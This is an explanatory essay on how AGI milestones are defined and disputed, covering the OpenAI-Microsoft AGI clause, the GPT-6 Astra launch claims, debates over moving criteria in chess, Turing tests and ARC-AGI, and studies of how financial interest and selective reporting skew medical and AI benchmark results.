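For seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which each company's rights would change if AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to get the money it needed.

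OpenAI's published rule was that its own board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2024) explained in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that any AGI system would then fall outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI because it could keep its most valuable technology or sell it to someone else. Microsoft would benefit if the board did not declare AGI, but had no say in the decision. Its main protection was that OpenAI still needed its money and computers.

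OpenAI's board was hardly a neutral judge of whether the company had reached AGI. By July 2024 its eight members included Altman, and it was very different from the board in place before his brief removal in November 2023. OpenAI had also just given its staff a five-level scale of progress, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The scale didn't include AGI, so outsiders couldn't tell which level the board would count as AGI.

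In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 to a second test for AGI, a financial definition that Willison quotes. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI would still gain from a finding that it had reached AGI, but Microsoft no longer had to fear one while the technology was far from earning that much.

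The profit test was less objective than it sounds. OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so someone would still have had to make a forecast, which is a matter of judgment just as a board's opinion is. Profit was also an odd measure of intelligence, because it depends on how a product is priced and marketed. A system that cured several diseases could fail the test if OpenAI gave the cures away, and a mediocre chatbot might pass with enough advertising.

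In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an "independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. It would also end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue, though OpenAI would have longer to make the payments. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

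Microsoft had less to lose than before if the panel agreed that OpenAI had reached AGI, because it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so if a declaration of AGI had raised OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft's stake would have gained about $27 billion. That might have made up for some of the lost revenue.

The Decoder complained that Microsoft and OpenAI had published no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of its members. Without these, outsiders couldn't judge whether the panel would actually be independent. Both companies' chief executives had also dismissed the idea of an AGI milestone, which their contract relied on. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AGI was "not a super useful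 term".

The panel had another weakness, which better criteria would not have fixed. It could reject a premature declaration, but as OpenAI described the process, it had no role until OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid regulation, the panel could not have said so.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI's president later confirmed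 that AGI no longer had any contractual effect.

| Rule | Who decided | Who gained from a yes | Who gained from a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original public rule | OpenAI's board | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Reported 2023 test | Not disclosed | OpenAI, once its systems could earn about $100 billion | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel | OpenAI, and Microsoft partly as a shareholder | Microsoft, as a customer and licensee |
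| April 2026 | Nobody | Neither, under the contract | Neither, under the contract |

Two of the world's richest technology companies had good reason to want a workable test of AGI, but they repeatedly replaced theirs and finally settled on a date and a cap. This suggests that a private definition is hard to keep when large sums depend on it. It doesn't prove that no good test is possible, since the companies may have dropped the clause mainly because the uncertainty was bad for business.

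### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just over four months after the clause disappeared. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Greg Brockman's claim about AGI was unclear. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he also left readers to decide for themselves, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, though the article's headline omits that hedge. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer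 a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without consequence.

Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. The end of the clause removed one of OpenAI's motives for declaring AGI too early, but it also left no other company with a contractual reason to object, as Microsoft had been the only one. It is hard to say whether these changes made Brockman's statement more or less believable.

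Only days earlier, Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But at a preview of Astra for customers, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). His dismissal of the term is weak evidence against Brockman's claim, since he was objecting to the word and not to the idea that Astra was a great advance. Both men had an interest in people believing that Astra was a great advance, because OpenAI was about to sell it to businesses and subscribers.

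Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents. He was therefore likely to endorse a powerful new model whether or not it was AGI, so his endorsement adds very little to Brockman's.

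### Brockman's argument

Brockman made a better case in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He called AGI a "blurry thing" because people have their own definitions of it. He suggested that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

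Brockman judges a system by whether it behaves as people would expect a real AI to behave, learning from them and adapting to their needs. The mechanism doesn't matter much to him, so a model can do this by writing notes and using them later, even if the model itself has not changed. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this reliance on notes a contortion, but Brockman could reply that people rely on notebooks too, and that an employer cares whether an assistant remembers an instruction, not where the memory is stored.

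His other main argument was about using computers. In 2015 OpenAI's founders had imagined an AI that could see a screen and control a keyboard and mouse, and so help with any task that people do on a computer. Until recently, an AI system could use most software only if a programmer had written a connector for it, and some programs didn't allow connectors. Astra can operate ordinary software as a person does, an ability Brockman called "almost this universal connector". He acknowledged that companies would still need ways to supervise what it did.

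This is a reasonable argument that Astra is more general than earlier models. A system that can open almost any program can attempt far more kinds of work than one that can only answer questions, but it may still do the work badly. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, according to OpenAI's own results, which the AGI Society collected. Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", which was true in one harness, where Astra scored 99.9%, but not in the other, where it scored 62.7%.

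His prediction about "most people's AGI threshold" is different because it concerns how people use the term "AGI". A survey could test it, but an employer could not learn from the result whether Astra could do the job.

### The replies

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He promised to eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't, but he gave no examples. His standard was also stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work, so an AI that failed at some things a child can do might still meet it.

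Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, at what tasks, and with what tools. She didn't believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it against. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports withholding a verdict more than it supports concluding that Astra falls short.

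The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, came closest to withholding a verdict on whether Astra is AGI. It compared Astra's published results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed, rather than choosing one definition. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Anyone can fill those gaps by running the missing tests, though a society devoted to AGI research might prefer the question to stay open.

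## Case record: critics and companies changing the criteria

People who believe an AI company's announcement often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts, that is, changing the verdict on a milestone by changing its criterion after seeing the result. The complaint is much older than Astra. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which people stop counting a solution as evidence of intelligence once researchers have found it, leaving the field with only its unsolved problems. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. This pattern is now known as the AI effect.

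According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), a review of how researchers test AI, tasks stop counting as AI problems once someone solves them "without full-fledged intelligence". If so, people may be right to change their minds, because the machine has shown that the task needs less intelligence than they thought. A less charitable explanation is that they don't want to concede. Either way, people would drop a criterion after a machine meets it, so a long list of dropped criteria can't show which explanation is correct. What people said before the result is more informative.

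### Chess

In the same book, Hofstadter himself guessed that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in a match the following year.

This looks suspicious, because critics stressed the limits of brute calculation most when a machine was winning with it. If Deep Blue had lost, some of them would probably have cited the defeat as evidence that machines can't think.

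But the critics were right about Deep Blue. A person who plays chess at Kasparov's level can also read a newspaper and plan a journey, so chess skill is a good sign of wider abilities in people, but Deep Blue had only the chess skill. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Anyone who agreed with him then could be unimpressed by Deep Blue in 1997 without changing any criterion.

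### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wanted to avoid arguing over the word "think". He wrote that if its meaning depended on common usage, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He set no strict pass mark. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), later writers often say a machine passes if no more than about 70% of interrogators identify it.

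Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, reported in March 2025 that a machine had passed the Turing test. Their interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen, then chose which was the person. Some systems had a "persona", an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human. The figures for the 15-minute games come from Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, and the rest come from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

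| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* points out that a perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so it must have fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real people did. Interrogators tended to take spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a model could do better by seeming to know less.

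These results are good evidence that the game is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can answer far more questions than ELIZA, yet interrogators picked the two as the human about equally often. Removing the persona halved GPT-4.5's score but did not make the model less capable. Bergen concluded that the game increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Some critics denied that any machine had really passed. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran the three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. They published in January 2025, two months before Jones and Bergen announced GPT-4.5's result, so their demand for longer games was not invented to dismiss it. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games partly address the objection, but GPT-5 might still do worse without a time limit.

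Other critics accept that machines can pass but deny that it matters much, and several had objected to the game years earlier. Chollet complained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such tests leave the measurement of intelligence to "unreliable human judges" who have no clear definition of it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Science* in 2024 that the game reflects human assumptions more than intelligence. eWeek quoted her argument in its report on the 2025 result, *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that language models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test", and compared them to ELIZA, which also fooled people.

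The Turing test still has defenders. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) accepts that machines can now pass the test, but argues that the usual criticisms largely come from a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA. Gonçalves thinks Turing's own argument withstands most of them.

To be consistent, critics who cited decades of failures at the game as evidence that machines couldn't think must count a success as some evidence that they can, though it can be much weaker evidence. Suppose an intelligent machine would pass 95% of the time and an unintelligent one 40% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the machine is intelligent by 0.60/0.05 = 12, while a pass multiplies them by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

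### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are a more awkward case because their creators have twice replaced the first version, which Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only ideas that children acquire by about age four, such as what an object is. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

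In December 2024 ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had made a breakthrough on these puzzles. A second version with harder puzzles followed in early 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public had solved each puzzle in it, but the best entry in that year's contest scored only 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later reached 54% with extra software that repeatedly refined its answers. The third version, released in 2026, replaced the grids with interactive games.

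Chollet has changed his tests but kept his 2019 definition of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. An AI developer could still reasonably complain that each success only led to a harder test, but in December 2024 Chollet set an end point. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that ordinary people can do easily and AI can't.

ARC Prize also found a flaw in the first two versions. Its software gives models the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet one version of Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. The model had almost certainly seen many such puzzles in training. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had trained it on them deliberately, or how much this had helped. They still accepted that reasoning models could adapt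 somewhat beyond what they had learned.

A low score on a new version of ARC-AGI is poor evidence that AI is far from human ability, because the designers select puzzles that people find easy and AI systems fail. If a system could solve 99% of the puzzles that people find easy, designers could still try 1,000 ideas, keep the ten it fails, and have a test on which people score 100% and the system scores zero. The number of ideas the designers discarded would be better evidence, and ARC Prize could publish it.

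Chollet's stopping rule also depends on the test designers' imagination. Now that a model has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, applying the rule means finding out whether anyone can create a fourth version. If designers tried for a year and failed, Chollet could say either that AGI had arrived or that they needed better ideas.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In their February 2026 *Nature* comment, Chen and his three coauthors accused sceptics of demanding more from machines than from people. According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy, expert work such as winning an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They argued that the best language models had already reached the second tier, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all people.

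They answered several objections by comparing models with people. In response to the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, they noted that people have false memories. They also argued that models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Such comparisons are a good way to avoid inventing a new requirement every time AI meets an old one.

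The same test score can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic. But The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that beat people at advanced mathematics and sometimes failed at elementary problems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will go on mixing superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. If so, examiners need to test more of a machine's abilities directly, and asking for this is not prejudice.

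Marcus and his colleagues Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied that Chen's side had redefined AGI. They argued that researchers originally used the term for systems that cope flexibly with unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks doesn't show that a system can do this. In a social media post quoted in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro added that the same behaviour can come from completely different processes.

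Marcus and his colleagues make a complaint about novelty that has a long history, but their complaint about processes is harder to support with the definition they cite. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and their definition doesn't specify how the agent must achieve them. Marcus and his colleagues also reject economic definitions of AGI, yet cite AI's small predicted effect on productivity as evidence that AGI has not arrived.

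Critics dismissed AI's solutions to some Erdős problems because the models had mostly recombined existing techniques, and because some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI produced in November, since that problem is well known. The objection about recombining techniques might apply to almost any proof, including many by people, unless critics explain beforehand what would count as a new technique.

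Chen and his coauthors have a similar problem. They defined AGI as a system able to match people at nearly every cognitive task. When critics said this would include controlling a body, Chen's group called the requirement anthropocentric. But as Daniel Story observed in a comment on Daily Nous, the group's own definition already used people as the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026) adds that the group slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

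Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, proposed a criterion that seems impossible to meet. He argued that we know language models work by predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without assuming intelligence. To show that a system was intelligent, he would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. But a computer's program and hardware always account for its behaviour, however clever that behaviour is. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same rule would imply that people aren't intelligent either. Vannacci avoided this by exempting people, whose behaviour he said needs no alternative explanation.

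### How developers change the criteria

AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, as Musser observes, but leading companies now try to erase it. Lowering a standard can be as misleading as raising one, and *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) gives machine translation as an example. Early researchers judged a system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, since a mistranslation could cause a political crisis. The field later celebrated systems that did an easier job well enough to sell.

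OpenAI has defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work and as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it in terms of profits. These changes didn't always make the milestone easier to reach, since the profit threshold would have delayed it.

Companies have also moved on to a new goal without anyone settling whether they had reached the old one. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Later that year Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. This usage helps companies sound ambitious, but it also makes it easier to deny that AGI has arrived.

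Another option is to drop the term AGI. Altman dismissed it as marketing days before OpenAI's president used it to launch Astra. But people who want to drop the term are not necessarily avoiding a verdict. In February 2026, Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, and three coauthors proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", according to drawanowl's *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*. They object to the idea of general intelligence itself, and they named another goal that people could hold them to.

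### Why commentators might deny progress

Critics of AI can have interests too, although the evidence usually shows only that an interest exists, not that it changed anyone's judgement. Marcus has a public record to defend. He wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on a premise he had "long argued was unlikely to succeed". He has also written six books about AI and cognitive science, and founded an AI company that Uber bought. These facts are documented, but it is conjecture that they make him slower to recognise progress, and he might hold the same views if he had never published them.

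There is better evidence that earlier predictions affect experts in general. In his research on political forecasting, Philip Tetlock found that experts whose predictions failed often insisted that they had nearly been right or had only misjudged the timing. AI critics may well do the same, and so may AI enthusiasts whose predicted dates have passed.

An audience can also reward a commentator for never changing his mind. Under Marcus's reply to the *Nature* comment, one reader wrote that "nothing has changed" and that language models still had all the same flaws. A writer with many such readers might lose some by saying that a flaw was gone. Companies' admirers presumably put similar pressure on optimistic commentators. Nobody seems to have measured whether this pressure influences what AI critics write.

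Professional standing is another plausible motive, though this is also conjecture. Academics who have spent their careers on a rival approach to AI would lose prestige if language models proved to be enough, and specialists may not want a machine to match them. On the other side, Chen and his coauthors gained a prominent article and publicity from their university by making a bold claim.

Mikhail Belkin, one of those coauthors, suggests that people resist the idea of intelligent machines because it threatens their belief that humans are unique. An experiment by the psychologists Santoro and Monin partly supports this. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either progress in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential various traits were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines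 seemed to lack, such as personality and morality. The experiment shows that news about AI can change people's idea of what makes humans special, but it does not show that such news makes experts deny what AI can do.

### Telling revision from evasion

Readers usually can't discover a commentator's motives for changing a criterion, but they can check whether anyone named the flaw in the old criterion before the result, whether the new one applies to every system (including people, where that makes sense), and whether its author would accept a passing result. The answers differ a good deal between cases.

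| Change | Flaw named before the result | Applies to every system | Would accept a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues remove the Turing test's time limit | Yes, before GPT-4.5's result | Yes | Probably |
| ARC Prize replaces ARC-AGI-2 | Partly | Yes | Only when nobody can design another such test |
| Marcus and colleagues require robustness | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because they set no pass mark |
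| Vannacci requires behaviour that the mechanism can't explain | His letter came afterwards | No, it exempts people | Not from any ordinary computer |

A criticism that fails the first check can still be valid. ARC Prize had to test Gemini to discover that the model had learned the colours used in ARC Prize's puzzles. Critics who find a flaw after a test should give evidence that others can examine, as ARC Prize did, and say whether the flaw would also invalidate results they liked.

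Marcus has gone further towards accepting that an AI has passed a test than his *Nature* reply suggests, because he publicly bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on what AI would be able to do. Brockman's prediction about people's AGI thresholds did not commit OpenAI to any particular test.

Some critics say that no test result would persuade them that a model is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that a big enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When a reader asked whether excellent performance could ever be enough on its own, he replied, "No, of course not." Maudlin has never treated performance as the criterion, so he isn't changing his criteria when he dismisses a high score. Evidence that a model produces its answers in much the same way as people do might change his mind.

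## Studies of whether financial interest changes what experts report

Critics often say that AI companies exaggerate because they have products to sell, and enthusiasts say that critics have reputations to protect, but neither side usually has evidence that an interest changed anyone's judgement. Medicine has a good deal of such evidence, because researchers have been comparing studies funded by drug companies with other studies since the mid-1990s.

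### Drug trials and tobacco reviews

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find the product effective, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

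Part of that gap may be innocent, because a company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics that had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

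Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's involvement raised its drug's reported effectiveness by 49%. Someone who trusted that average would reduce a manufacturer's result by about a third rather than ignore it.

Financial interest may matter even more when experts interpret existing evidence. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Judging AI milestones is more like writing these reviews than running a drug trial, since the reviewers were deciding what a body of results showed.

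The gap doesn't show how many people changed their views because of the money, since tobacco companies could have hired people who already doubted the danger. Tobacco was also an extreme case. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry mainly aimed to create controversy about the risks and suppressed research that didn't support its position.

### How bias enters without false data

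Cochrane found that sponsored trials were about as good as other trials on most standard checks of study quality, and better at hiding from the people involved who was getting which treatment. So a reader can't rule out bias by confirming that a study was well run.

Most of the effect Oostrom found came from which trials were published. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and a company runs 20 trials in which its own drug wins ten times. If it publishes nine of the wins and three of the losses, its drug wins 75% of the published trials, even though every trial was run honestly. The sponsorship effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring advance registration of trials in 2005, though attitudes to openness were also changing then.

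Registration has not removed the association between funding and results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials with mixed funding. Companies might have fully funded the trials of their most promising products, so this comparison is weaker evidence of bias than Oostrom's.

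Oostrom also found that companies tended to choose weaker drugs for comparison. AI companies can similarly compare a new model with a competitor's outdated scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, mentions this practice.

Financial interest can also affect how conclusions are worded. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with the results 17% less often in sponsored studies than in others. OpenAI's announcement of an automated research intern may be a similar case, since it sounded more impressive than the company's own figures on how often agents needed help.

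In a *BMJ* study described in Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials*, Rosa Ahn and colleagues found that trials were more likely to have positive results if the lead researcher had financial ties to the drug industry, even after accounting for who funded the trial. AI company employees who own shares in their employer may have a much larger stake than a doctor who receives a consulting fee.

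### Why AI is only an analogy

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effect in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare. AI models change every few months, and different sponsors seldom test the same two models in the same way. Drug trials also have a defined outcome, such as a score on a depression scale, while a judgment about whether a system is AGI depends on which definition the judge uses.

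Some AI claims are much easier to check than medical ones. Outsiders can repeat a benchmark on a released model within days, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. But the direction of bias is harder to predict for AI, because an AI company can lose when its model looks dangerous, while a drug company nearly always gains when its drug looks effective.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

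Something similar to selective publication happens on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before its Llama 4 release in 2025, and Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, while academic laboratories tested none.

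Testing many versions raises the best score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each have a true score of 1,200, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest measured score will then average about 1,220.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

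The site's operators disputed much of the paper in Arena's *our response*.

| Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many versions | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could do the same if there was capacity |
| Testing many versions could add about 100 points | That came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive |
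| The same model got noticeably different scores | The margins of error overlapped |
| Training on the site's data could improve performance by 112% | That result came from a separate test with 500 fixed questions and an AI judge |

Arena is right about the identical copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain a 17-point gap. Arena also has a good case against the simulation. Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, estimates the effect at roughly a tenth of what they claimed.

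But ordinary luck allows a company to gain by picking its highest score. New votes will gradually remove the advantage if the model stays on the site, but they come too late to change the headlines on launch day. Willison complained that Arena's first replies avoided this issue, since companies could still hide the scores of the versions they rejected. In its longer reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 versions, and the conference edition of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept it.

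Choosing the best version isn't cheating if the versions really differ, and Arena argues that helping developers find it is useful. But the version people prefer in a short chat may not be the most capable, or the one the public gets. Sarma and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a special version, tuned for conversation, that differed substantially from the released model. This seems to conflict with Arena's stated policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that different models were used for different benchmarks.

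Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. They disclosed this. Arena was defending its own product, and pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had submitted no private versions before their experiment.

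### Selective scores and undeclared ties

*GardenBench* (2026) observes that developers usually choose which benchmarks to report when they launch a model, so they can leave out those on which it did badly. Other people's tests could fill the gaps, but Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that these could rarely be compared with developers' own results. They collected about 102,000 published results, and only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. They could compare different organisations' scores on the same measure in 181 sets of results, and in 52% of these the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold.

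That 52% counts differences in both directions, some of which would arise by chance, so it is not a rate of exaggeration. A clearer sign of a problem is how little companies disclosed about their tests. For 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers had published none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Outsiders had published only 17% of them, so financial interest can't fully explain the poor reporting.

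*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested statistically whether companies game benchmarks and found little sign of it. It compared models' apparent ability on nine recent benchmarks that leading companies had publicised with their ability on ten that they hadn't. If companies trained for the tests they advertise, or advertised only flattering results, models should look better on the publicised ones. They did, but only by 0.12 units on the paper's scale of ability. The paper equates this to a sixth of a year's progress, but its own central estimate of 0.55 units a year would make it more than a fifth.

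Random divisions of the benchmarks produced gaps that large about 22% of the time on average, so the difference may be chance. But a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. The comparison also wouldn't show whether developers report higher scores than outsiders can reproduce on the same test. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that the scores outsiders get are often substantially lower.

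Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found at least one company-affiliated author on 28% of them, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Papers normally name an author's employer, but readers may have no way to know about shares or consulting fees. Bosten and Kleinberg counted every company affiliation as a conflict and did not test whether company-affiliated authors reached different conclusions.

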